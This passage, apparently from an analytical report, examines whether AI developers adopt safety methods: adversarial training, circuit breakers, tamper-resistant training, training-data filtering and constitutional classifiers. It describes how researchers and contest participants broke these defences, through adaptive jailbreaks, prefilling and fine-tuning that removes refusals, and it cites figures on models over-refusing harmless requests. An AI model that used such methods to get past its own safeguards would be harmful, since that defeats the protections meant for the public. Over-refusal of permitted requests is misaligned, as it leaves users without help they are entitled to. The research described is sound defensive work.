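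### Why developers use it on language models

In contrast, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds near-universal use of adversarial training for language models. It bases this finding on a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers on training a helpful and harmless assistant and a 2024 survey of attacks and defences. Neither records what each developer does, so the finding is better evidence that the practice is common than that every company follows it.

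Adversarial training has also changed in practice. A language model developer might collect requests for bomb-making instructions written in Morse code or Swahili, pair each with a refusal, and add the pairs to the training data. This doesn't require finding the worst possible change to every example.

FAR.AI's *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* describes a small experiment of this kind. The researchers first trained language models on 2,000 clean examples of simple sorting tasks, such as separating spam from ordinary email. In each round that followed, they attacked the model by adding ten tokens (words or pieces of words) to the end of messages. They then added 200 of the attacked examples, with the correct answers, to the training data and trained the model again.

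The researchers tested the models on film reviews, using an attack that searched three times as long as the version used in training. After ten rounds of adversarial training, the attack succeeded less than 20% of the time against the larger models and about half the time against the smaller ones. The larger models also learned to resist a kind of attack not used in training. All the models were small, with at most about a billion parameters, and sorting messages is much easier than answering any question a user might ask.

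The experiment helps explain why the cost fell. In image classification, developers had to run an attack on every picture throughout training. With a language model, they can add a limited number of attacked examples during fine-tuning, the shorter stage that follows the main training, so the attacks don't have to multiply the cost of the whole training run. Finding good attacks still takes work, especially if a company pays people to invent them, and each round costs more with a larger model.

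The benefit rose as well. Few people had a reason to alter the pixels of a photograph by 3%, but anyone with a chatbot account can try a jailbreak. Some jailbreaks could help a user commit a crime, and the developer's name is on the answer, so preventing them protects both the public and the company's reputation.

Adversarial training also became easier to integrate. Developers were already using human feedback to train their assistants to be helpful and to refuse some requests. They can add jailbreaks and suitable refusals to the data for that same process without redesigning the model or running another system beside it.

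### Wide use and slow progress

Near-universal use of adversarial training has not made models reliably robust. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that researchers had improved adversarial training that year and that attacks were succeeding less often. Even so, attackers who had ten tries at a prompt injection, an input designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time. If the tries were independent, each would succeed only about 7% of the time, so a model can resist the great majority of individual attacks and still offer little protection against someone who keeps trying.

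Part of the reason is that developers can train a model only against failures they have found, and when they fix one, attackers look for another. The formula for image classifiers avoids this problem in principle because it covers every change in S, and researchers had a good way of approximating the worst one. The worst change to a text is harder to approximate because an attacker can rewrite a request in any words and at any length, and the number of possibilities grows exponentially with length. A program also can't nudge a word slightly in the most damaging direction, as it can a pixel. Schwinn and colleagues noted in 2025 that people were still better than automated attacks at finding jailbreaks.

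Developers have therefore adopted a cheaper method with a weaker guarantee, which makes it hard to defend the claim that they were slow to adopt adversarial training. Uptake seems to have been low for image classifiers, but most companies had little reason to want the method. For language models there was hardly any delay, since the older of the two works that Bengio and colleagues cite dates from 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Adversarial training is not an example of a cheap, effective safeguard that developers refused.

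The use of adversarial training in language models is also weak evidence for optimists, who expect developers to accept costly alignment methods. Even a developer unwilling to pay much for safety would adopt a method this cheap and useful. A developer that trains against a few thousand old jailbreaks and one that employs a large team to find new ones would both count as users. A better test is how much developers spend on adversarial training beyond the point where it helps them commercially, but outsiders can seldom tell because companies differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

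The pessimists can still argue that developers adopted the easy version of adversarial training and neglected stronger methods. Researchers have proposed larger-scale adversarial training and new algorithms that alter a model's internal processing, including circuit breakers. These proposals would support the pessimists only if developers left one of them unused even though it worked well and had few drawbacks.

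## Circuit breakers, a cheap defence of disputed strength

Circuit breakers seem to be the pessimists' best example of a method that developers may have neglected, because installing them on a small model took minutes and their inventors reported excellent results. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) designed them to work without finding each jailbreak in advance, which adversarial training requires. People can ask for bomb-making instructions in countless ways, but the instructions vary much less, so they trained models to break down whenever they began to produce a harmful answer, whatever the prompt.

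### How the method works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. The circuit breaker method changes the activations that accompany harmful answers and leaves the rest unchanged.

The method needs two collections of text. The first contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with an uncensored model. The second contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that already refuses most harmful requests may not produce the activations the researchers want to change when it reads one. For these models, the researchers deleted some of the requests and kept the harmful answers, so that the model processed the text as if it had already started to comply.

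The researchers then made two copies of the model, froze one and trained the other. Both copies read the same text. For harmful text, the loss is

L_s = max(0, cos(h, h′)),

where h is the frozen copy's activations and h′ is the trained copy's. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose that the frozen copy's activations are just (3, 4). If the trained copy's are (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96, and the loss is high. If they are (4, −3), the cosine and the loss are both zero. Training therefore pushes the activations away from the direction that the original model used to write the harmful answer. Taking the maximum with zero means there is no reward for pushing them past a right angle.

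For ordinary text, the loss is the distance between the two lists,

L_r = ‖h − h′‖,

so any change to the model's normal activations counts against it. The total loss at step t of T is

L = α(1 − t/2T) L_s + α(t/2T) L_r,

where α sets the overall strength. At the start, all the weight is on disrupting harmful answers. By the end, the two terms have equal weight.

To check that the method worked as intended, Zou and colleagues gave a trained model the first words of a harmful answer. Before the model had written anything itself, its activations differed sharply from the original model's from the tenth layer onwards, which was the first of the two layers they had targeted.

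### What it cost and what its inventors reported

Training took 20 minutes on one high-end processor, for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The finished models needed no additional computing to run. Zou and colleagues tested them on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks, and compared one of them with an adversarially trained model:

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Instruction-following score (out of 10) | Harmless requests refused |
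|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 76.7% | 7.60 | 2.0% |
| Mistral, adversarially trained | 31.7% | 6.00 | 10.6% |
| Mistral with circuit breakers | 9.8% | 7.53 | 3.4% |
| Llama 3, original | 38.1% | 8.05 | 2.2% |
| Llama 3 with circuit breakers | 3.8% | 8.00 | 6.2% |

The first column of figures shows averages over plain requests and nine kinds of attack. One attack was prefilling, the feature that Anthropic's critics wanted the company to disable. Prefilling succeeded against the original Llama model 84.9% of the time and against the version with circuit breakers 3.3% of the time. With circuit breakers, scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by half a point for Llama and not at all for Mistral.

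The main drawback of circuit breakers was that they made the Llama model refuse more harmless requests, 31 out of 500 instead of 11. That would annoy some customers, but Anthropic was already selling a model, Claude 3 Opus, that refused 103 of the same 500.

Zou and colleagues limited their claims to conversations with a single exchange and to content that a model should never produce. They also found that training on one category of harm protected mainly against similar categories, so a developer would need examples of every kind of harm it wanted to prevent.

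The twenty-minute figure also understates the work for a large developer. Its models are much bigger, and the method alters their weights, a kind of change that Shah described as hard to make without disturbing something else. The running cost, R in the adoption rule, was close to zero apart from the extra refusals, but the integration cost, I, could have been considerable.

### The 2024 jailbreaking contest

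Two of the inventors, Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, had a commercial interest in the method. They co-founded Gray Swan, which sells security products for AI systems. According to Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, they are now its chief executive and chief scientist.

In September and October 2024 the company held a public contest to jailbreak 25 models, some of them its own. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants and about 100,000 attempts. Under the rules in *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, participants did not know which model they were attacking, and a model counted as jailbroken once someone made it comply with three harmful requests. The first person to jailbreak a model won $1,000, or $2,000 if it was one of the last five not yet jailbroken.

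Only two models resisted well, both of them Gray Swan prototypes, as AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) reports. The other 23 all fell. (A contestant, Croft, in *Surviving Power Outages, Beta Bugs, and Exploits*, remembers three unbroken Gray Swan models.)

Hundreds of contestants with money at stake are a harder test than a fixed list of old jailbreaks, and hiding the models' names made it harder for them to favour or avoid particular companies. But the result is weak evidence about circuit breakers in particular. The two prototypes used them only as "part of their defenses", and the contest didn't include the same models without circuit breakers, so it is impossible to tell how much circuit breakers contributed to the resistance. The contest also didn't score usefulness, so a model that refused every request would have survived too. And contestants had to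 succeed with a single message, which is the setting Zou and colleagues had designed the method for.

Gray Swan both organised and won the contest. The AI Frontiers article is not independent either, since one of its authors co-founded Gray Swan. Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the circuit-breaker paper, runs the Center for AI Safety, which funds AI Frontiers. The article discloses both connections.

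### What independent tests found

Schwinn and Geisler published the first independent test, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), within weeks of the original paper. They repeated one of that paper's attacks with a few simple changes. Zou and colleagues had reported that the original attack succeeded 15.7% of the time against the Mistral model with circuit breakers and 9.6% of the time against the Llama one. The modified attack succeeded 100% of the time against both.

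This attack requires direct access to a model's internals, so it is a realistic threat to open-weight models but not to models that a company serves from its own computers. It also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers. The test therefore showed that the original evaluation was too favourable, but did not show how well circuit breakers would protect a closed chatbot. Schwinn and Geisler added, however, that other testers were already finding working jailbreaks written by hand, which threaten any chatbot.

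In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published a much broader test, *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked twelve published defences, adapting their approach to each one, and jailbroke the circuit-breaker model on 100% of the HarmBench requests they tried.

Most of the other defences did little better. The majority had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Several defend against instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email. Among these, the attack success rate rose from a reported 2% to 96% for MetaSecAlign, and from about 1% on a standard set of attacks to more than 95% for Spotlighting. The strongest of the four filters tested still let through 71% of attacks.

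Such large gaps arise because a defence's inventors usually test it against a fixed list of known attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs given little computing power, whereas real attackers can study the defence and adapt to it. As Schwinn and colleagues argued, a low attack success rate may therefore show only that the attack was weak. A developer should treat the rate reported in a new defence's own paper as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

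Nasr and colleagues did not pick their twelve defences at random, so we can't infer from their results what fraction of all published defences would fail. They also assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work it would take. A defence that fails this test may still stop an attacker who gives up quickly. Their findings are therefore compatible with the contest result, which concerned different models and attackers limited to one message. But the 100% figure means that a developer could not rely on circuit breakers alone against a capable and persistent attacker.

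### Whether large developers use it

One large developer, xAI, has publicly named the method. Its February 2025 draft risk framework listed three safeguards that the company "may potentially utilize" for future versions of its chatbot, Grok: training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and circuit breakers, for which it cited Zou and colleagues' paper. The August 2025 framework no longer included circuit breakers. Its safeguards were safety training, written instructions to the model, and filters, and the June 2026 framework has the same three kinds.

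xAI gave no reason for the change. It may have tried circuit breakers and found them wanting, or never tried them, or left them out of a document that was not meant to list everything. The removal suggests that xAI does not use them, but it isn't proof.

There is even less evidence about the industry as a whole. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes safeguards that members of the Frontier Model Forum, a group of AI developers, use or are researching. The examples in its summary include linear probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of trouble, but not circuit breakers. The Forum cautions that its list is not exhaustive, and a developer might also keep a safeguard secret to avoid helping attackers. The public record therefore shows that large developers have not publicized circuit breakers much, but not that they refused to use them.

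If developers did pass over circuit breakers, it probably wasn't because they didn't know about them. Gray Swan says it supplies robustness products and analysis to laboratories including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were also on Nasr and colleagues' team, which had shown by late 2025 that the method could be broken.

Another possible explanation is that developers chose probes instead. Zou and colleagues tested probes as an alternative to circuit breakers, stopping the model's answer when the probe detected something harmful. On a smaller set of five tests, the Llama model answered 32.6% of harmful requests without either defence, 9.0% with a linear probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. The probe was weaker, and the attackers in this test did not know it was there. But it does not change the model's weights, so it is much easier to add to a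 finished product. A developer that chose probes would have adopted the central idea of watching for harmful activations without the part that was hardest to integrate.

### How much a refusal would show

Circuit breakers required very little extra computation. If the method worked and the large developers did decide against it, that would be strong evidence that they would give up little for robustness. The evidence would be weak if the method didn't work.

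The two independent tests favour the second reading. Both broke the method completely, and the favourable results all come from people with a stake in it. But a defence can work to a degree, and the pessimists can fairly reply that a developer eager for safety would have added a cheap, imperfect defence as one of several layers. That reply is weaker because the method increased refusals of harmless requests and required changing the weights, and because filters or probes could do some of the same work.

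This verdict does not depend entirely on hindsight. In June 2024 a developer had only the inventors' impressive figures and a decade of experience with defences that had looked equally impressive at first. By July it also had Schwinn and Geisler's result and their warning about handwritten jailbreaks. The contest that autumn was a reason to reconsider the method, at least for closed models, and the most damaging test did not appear until October 2025. A developer deciding in late 2024 would therefore have had mixed evidence, and could reasonably have doubted the method without being sure that it failed.

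A developer could also have settled much of the doubt itself. Zou and colleagues had published their code and trained models, and Schwinn and Geisler exposed the weakness with only a few simple changes to an existing attack. A developer that cared about robustness had good reason to run such a test and would probably have been disappointed by the result, while one that cared little would not have bothered. Neither would have adopted circuit breakers, so an outside observer could not have told them apart.

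## Tamper resistance and filtered training data in open-weight models

The developer of a closed chatbot can put filters around its model, watch for suspicious accounts and ban them. These measures don't help once anyone can download the weights, because someone running the model on their own computer can leave out the filters, and the developer can't see what they do or recall the copy. Any remaining protection has to be in the weights, which the user can also change.

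Fine-tuning is the usual way to change open-weight models, and fine-tuning on only a few harmful examples can stop a model from refusing. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025, by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The fine-tuned model refused almost none of these requests and kept its scores on a hard science test.

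Safeguards are easy to remove because training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. Researchers have tried training models so that later attempts to retrain them fail. They have also tried keeping dangerous material out of the training data, so that an attacker has no such knowledge to recover.

### Training a model to resist retraining

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known attempt at the first remedy, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). The team overlaps with the inventors of circuit breakers. TAR is adversarial training against changes to the model's weights instead of changes to its input.

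The method first scrambles the model's activations on dangerous text, much as circuit breakers do. Fine-tuning can quickly undo that, so a second stage runs one training loop inside another. In the inner loop, the developer plays the attacker and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, for instance on text about dangerous biology. The outer loop then measures how much the attacked model has learned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. In symbols, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that solve

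min_θ λ₁ E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ₂ L_retain(θ).

attack(θ) is the model's weights after the attacker has finished, and E is the average over several kinds of attack. L_TR is low if the attacked model's predictions on dangerous text are still close to random guesses. L_retain is low if the model, before any attack, works normally on everything else. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each loss counts.

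For a model with 8 billion parameters, Tamirisa and colleagues repeated the outer loop 750 times on eight high-end processors, simulating about 48,000 steps of attack. They acknowledged that the computing needed would be a challenge for larger models. They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, mostly for 500 steps. To measure dangerous knowledge, they used WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Its questions cover subjects close to weapons work but are not hazardous themselves.

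| Subject and model | Unrelated questions correct | Dangerous subject correct, before attack | Dangerous subject correct, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, no defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Biology, TAR | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |
| Chemistry, no defence | 68.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| Chemistry, TAR | 56.5% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Cybersecurity, no defence | 68.2% | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| Cybersecurity, TAR | 60.7% | 23.6% | 28.6% |

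TAR looked like a large advance on biology, where the best of the other methods tested let attackers raise the model's score back to 61.3%. But it also lowered scores on unrelated questions by an average of 10.6 percentage points. A version of TAR meant to protect refusals did less well. After tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against it, compared with 72.5% against the ordinary model.

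The method resisted tampering less well when other researchers tested it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, ran three of the original attacks five times each. Each attack raised the model's score on dangerous biology above 60% in at least one run. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that had made their test attacks too similar to the ones used in training. After fixing it, they still saw consistent resistance for 500 steps, but not for 1,000.

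The side effects were worse than the original paper had suggested. In tests by Qi and colleagues, the model's score on school-level mathematics problems fell from 74.4 to 4.8, and it often answered harmless questions, such as what microbiology is, with nonsense. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that TAR cut accuracy on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning from about 45% to 18%, although part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format.

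Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with published defences, and made every one comply with harmful requests while keeping most of its ability. They also applied seven defences themselves, including TAR. None withstood a full-strength attack, though some held up better against a much weaker one.

Partial resistance can still be useful. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe, which may certify that an expert with common tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. But no company would sell a model that had lost most of its arithmetic ability in exchange for resisting a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. In the adoption rule, B was small and R enormous, so we can infer almost nothing about how much a developer would give up for safety from its decision to pass over TAR. Even researchers trying to make open-weight models safer left TAR out of their experiments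 in 2025, because it was delicate and needed a lot of compute.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Those researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested the second remedy in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025). They filtered the text used in pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of documents, to remove biology text that could help someone make a weapon. They then tested whether an attacker could put the knowledge back.

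Their filter works in two stages because reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would take a lot of computation. The first stage searches for words from a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. More than 90% of the documents contain fewer than two of these words and stay in, and this check takes very little computation. A small classifier then reads the rest to decide which are about dangerous subjects, so the filter can remove a paper on making pathogens more infectious but keep a news story that mentions them.

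The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 high-end processors. The percentage should be lower for larger models, because training a larger model takes more compute per document, while filtering takes the same amount.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They preferred to remove too much pre-training data rather than too little, so they skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist caught, about one in twelve. One filtered model used the two-stage filter only in a shorter final phase of training. Both filtered models were trained on as much text in total as the unfiltered one, because some of the remaining documents appeared twice.

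The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss in general knowledge or common sense. After they fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, the models still lacked most of the dangerous knowledge. Earlier defences had failed within a few hundred steps. Circuit breakers, which they tested for comparison, quickly lost their effect even when the fine-tuning text was harmless.

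O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 training steps is not much in absolute terms. An attacker who can run 100 steps can run thousands more with little extra effort, and each attack in their study took about 17 hours on two processors. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and their accompanying texts cost over $200,000 to produce, and those are fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous information.

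Filtering, however thorough, also cannot stop a model from using information that someone pastes into the conversation or that the model retrieves through a search engine. Adding circuit breakers made the filtered models much worse at using such information, a benefit of that method that its critics' tests didn't cover. But nothing O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant text.

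Filtering seems to work for facts, which a model can learn only from the few documents that contain them, but it has worked much less well for behaviour, and this further limit matters more for alignment. Models that other researchers trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to go along with a bad request. If they are right, filters of this kind could keep a misaligned model ignorant of virology without making it any less misaligned.

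### What happened with gpt-oss

OpenAI had filtering tools before anyone published these results. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes removing information hazards from that model's training data, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reused those filters for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets to about half their size.

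OpenAI detected little effect from the halving. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut to its biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing requests. If the cut had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology than its general ability would predict, but it did not. They concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins".

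This is the best evidence against filtering, because gpt-oss is much larger than the models in *Deep Ignorance* and far closer to what companies sell. But the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving the papers on a subject, and a model could still learn the subject from the remaining half. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all of them. The two OpenAI models also differed in other ways, so the comparison was less controlled than training the same model with and without a filter. The results are compatible if filtering works only when it is thorough, but it remained unknown whether thorough filtering works on a model of this size.

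OpenAI had another reason not to filter more strictly. Wallace and colleagues tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could, simulating an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. In biology and cybersecurity, the resulting model did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. On most of the biology tests, an open-weight model from another company already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

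A single company can reasonably compare its release with existing models, but the practice is troubling across a whole industry. If each developer considers only how much danger its release adds to that of the open-weight models already available, it will usually conclude that the addition is small. Each can then skip filtering its training data, even as open-weight models become steadily more dangerous.

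### Which developers filter

Several large developers say they filter pre-training data for safety. O'Brien and colleagues cite statements from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, the first three of which have released open-weight models. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), for example, mentions "considerable safety filtering" meant to make harmful output less likely. In these statements, none of the companies explains precisely what it removed, how it did so, how much it removed or how well the filter worked. Readers therefore can't tell whether Google removed every paper on weaponising a virus or mainly insults and pornography.

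None of the companies cited is Chinese, although Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. The list was not meant to be complete, and a company might filter its data without saying so.

In the most recent assessment, FAR.AI's Gleave, whose team tests every leading open-weight model for jailbreaks, told The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026 that filtering training data was well tested but not yet common practice. He named only one release that had used it, gpt-oss, and spoke of tamper-resistant training only as a subject of research. FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to jailbreak an open-weight model, and Gleave thought open-weight developers could at least copy the refusal training that closed developers use.

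Open-weight developers also seem to do little to test what their models can do without safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which Gleave co-wrote, found no public evidence that the leading developers tested this thoroughly, and noted that Meta generally published no figures on the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, published a month later, are an exception.

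### Why filtering has spread slowly

Gleave's explanation was that developers are afraid to change pre-training. It costs orders of magnitude more than any other stage of training, and they already have a recipe they know will work better at a larger scale. "Don't rock the boat, basically," he said. A closed developer can also rely on other safeguards instead of asking its pre-training team to change anything. He called this the charitable view and thought developers had overlooked a good method.

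He also described a way to reduce the risk. FAR.AI was planning to test filtering on near-copies of Nemotron Nano, a small open-weight model from the chipmaker Nvidia, at about $100,000 a run. A run with a 120-billion-parameter model, the size of the larger gpt-oss, would cost about $2 million if it stopped when further training was no longer the most efficient use of computing. These are the costs of the experiments, not of adding a filter. If the experiments went well, a developer could start by filtering a very small part of its data and gradually filter more.

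For a developer of OpenAI's size, filtering training data is cheap, but testing at full size whether the filter damages the model is expensive. Training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million processor-hours, or $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. A filter that added 1% would cost $42,000, while one full-size test would cost nearly half as much as training the model. Since every company could use the results of such a test, each has a reason to wait for another to pay for it.

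Developers might, then, be unwilling to pay for safety, put off by the cost of integration, or afraid that their models will lose ability. The last two overlap, because a loss that a developer fears but hasn't measured is part of the integration cost, I in the adoption rule, and testing can reduce it. Once measured, the loss counts as a running cost, R.

O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may affect a model in ways that standard tests miss. Their models were also too weak to show whether filtering would harm the expert work in medicine or biology that customers pay for. But Gleave expects only a tiny number of users to mind the missing knowledge. He also points to gradient routing, an experimental technique that confines dangerous knowledge to one part of a model. The developer could then withhold that part from the public and give it to trusted laboratories.

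None of this refutes the pessimists' argument, which is stronger here than for adversarial training or circuit breakers. A published method made models far harder to misuse, using less than 1% more compute and causing no loss of ability that its inventors could measure. They released the code and the models. OpenAI had been using its own filters since 2024. Open-weight developers had no good substitute, since they can't monitor or ban users. Yet a year later the method was not common practice. A sympathetic expert attributed this to companies' reluctance to change something that worked, rather than to poor results when they tried the method.

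Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a pre-training run costs $100 million, filtering its data adds $1 million, and a test run adds $2 million. If there is still a 2% chance that the filter spoils the full run and the developer has to start again, that adds an expected $2 million. The total is $5 million, or 5% of the cost of the run. If the filter reduced by one in a million the chance of a pandemic that would cost $10 trillion, it would save the world an expected $10 million. A developer that refused to filter would be valuing that benefit at less than half of the $10 million.

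The reason for the delay is the most worrying part for alignment. If companies avoid filtering because they are unwilling to experiment with pre-training, they may also avoid alignment methods that have to start there. Gleave believes some methods will have to, because a model acquires most of its values in pre-training and later training mainly selects among personalities it has already learned. Such a method might require far more than the word search and small classifier used for filtering. A company that cared more could pay to remove this obstacle, as it could with the obstacles Shah described.

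The strength of the argument depends mostly on whether filtering works for large models. In August 2025, the evidence available to developers was one excellent result from small models and one disappointing result from a large one, and Gleave himself wanted further tests to make sure that the method works near the frontier. A year is also a short time to change the slowest part of a developer's work. Some of the largest developers do filter their training data, though outsiders can't tell how strictly.

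The earlier example with invented numbers shows roughly how strong this evidence is. If filtering has a 60% chance of working on large models, a developer's failure to adopt it raises the probability that the developer is unwilling from 0.50 to 0.65. If willing developers also fail to adopt 60% of working methods because integration is as hard as Shah describes, the probability rises only to 0.56.

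The experiments Gleave described could therefore strengthen or weaken the case that developers are unwilling to pay for safety. FAR.AI plans to publish as much of its data and filters as it safely can and share the rest privately with developers. If a thorough filter fails on a 120-billion-parameter model, the companies that waited will have lost nothing by waiting. If it works without reducing the model's ability, open-weight developers will have a tested filter that someone else paid for, and low willingness to pay will be one of the few remaining explanations for not using it.

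## Constitutional classifiers, a costly safeguard that was adopted

Constitutional classifiers are the clearest case of a developer accepting a noticeable cost for robustness. They are separate models that scan what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and they stop the exchange when it turns to forbidden subjects. Anthropic deployed them in 2025, although they had added 23.7% to computing costs in its own tests. By comparison, filtering training data added less than 1%, and most open-weight developers still did not do it.

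### How the classifiers work

The "constitution" is a list of rules in plain English about which content to allow and which to block. The one for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry and lists of common medicines, and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the rules about what to allow, the classifiers block too many innocent questions.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers turned such a list into training data. A model trained to be helpful and never refuse writes questions for every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and paraphrase the examples or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless text from contractors and train two classifiers on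 all of this data. If a new danger appears, they can edit the list and generate new examples.

The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier reads the answer while Claude is writing it, and after every token estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer there. For an answer of T tokens, the training loss is

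L = λ L_NTP + Σ_(t=1…T) L_BCE(y, p_t).

The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L_BCE grows as p_t moves away from y. L_NTP, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which helps prevent overfitting. Since the sum includes every token, a classifier that recognises a harmful answer only at the end has a high loss.

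Neither classifier changes Claude's weights, so Anthropic can add them to a finished model and retrain them without altering the model. Mistakes can still occur when integrating them. One tester appeared to have beaten the whole system, but the researchers then found that an error in their setup had let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the response.

### What the first tests found

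Sharma and colleagues wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most harmful requests in a domain. Someone with little training who wants to build a weapon needs many detailed answers and can't tell which are wrong, so a jailbreak that works on only one question is of limited use to them.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a first version of the classifiers, and 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. None described a jailbreak that got at least half of an unprotected model's detail on all ten questions. But this version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which would have made it useless as a product.

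On a sample of the testers' prompts, Claude's own refusal training lowered the success rate only from about 16% to 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

For a second version, the researchers used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. They tested it on thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks aimed at chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that the jailbreak success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, so the increase could be chance. Computing use rose by 23.7%. With the broader constitution from the first test, the same method wrongly refused more, about 1.74% of traffic.

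In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the classifiers meant to block answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least the first question spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50.

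The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told people whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real weapon-maker would have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also didn't update the classifiers during the week to fix weaknesses as people found them. However, once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, other attackers can use it without having to find their own.

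Anthropic ran these tests on its own system, as the makers of circuit breakers had. But it paid outsiders $150,000 over the two contests to break the system, and in the first it told them how the system was built. The contests were much closer to the adaptive attack that Nasr and colleagues used than to a test against a fixed list of old jailbreaks. By the spring of 2025 Anthropic had good evidence both that the classifiers turned jailbreaking from a quick job into days of skilled work and that they could fail.

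### The promise behind the deployment

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. It did so because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment made in 2023 not to release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. One of the policy's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make or use a weapon of mass destruction. For any model past that threshold, Anthropic had promised protection "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" it. Sharma and colleagues did their research as part of that commitment.

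Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was past the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that the company could not rule this out, and that it had already decided to protect its next top model either way so that it would be ready and could start learning how to run the safeguards. Anthropic called the step a precaution, but it had less freedom to refuse than that word suggests, because its policy also requires the safeguards when it has not determined that a model is far enough below the threshold.

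Anthropic published its favourable results for the classifiers at the start of February 2025. Later that month it released Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, under its older, lighter protections because it judged that model safely below the threshold. Three months later it applied the classifiers to Opus 4. The main change was in how dangerous the model might be, so an outsider would have been wrong to count Sonnet 3.7 as a refusal to use the classifiers.

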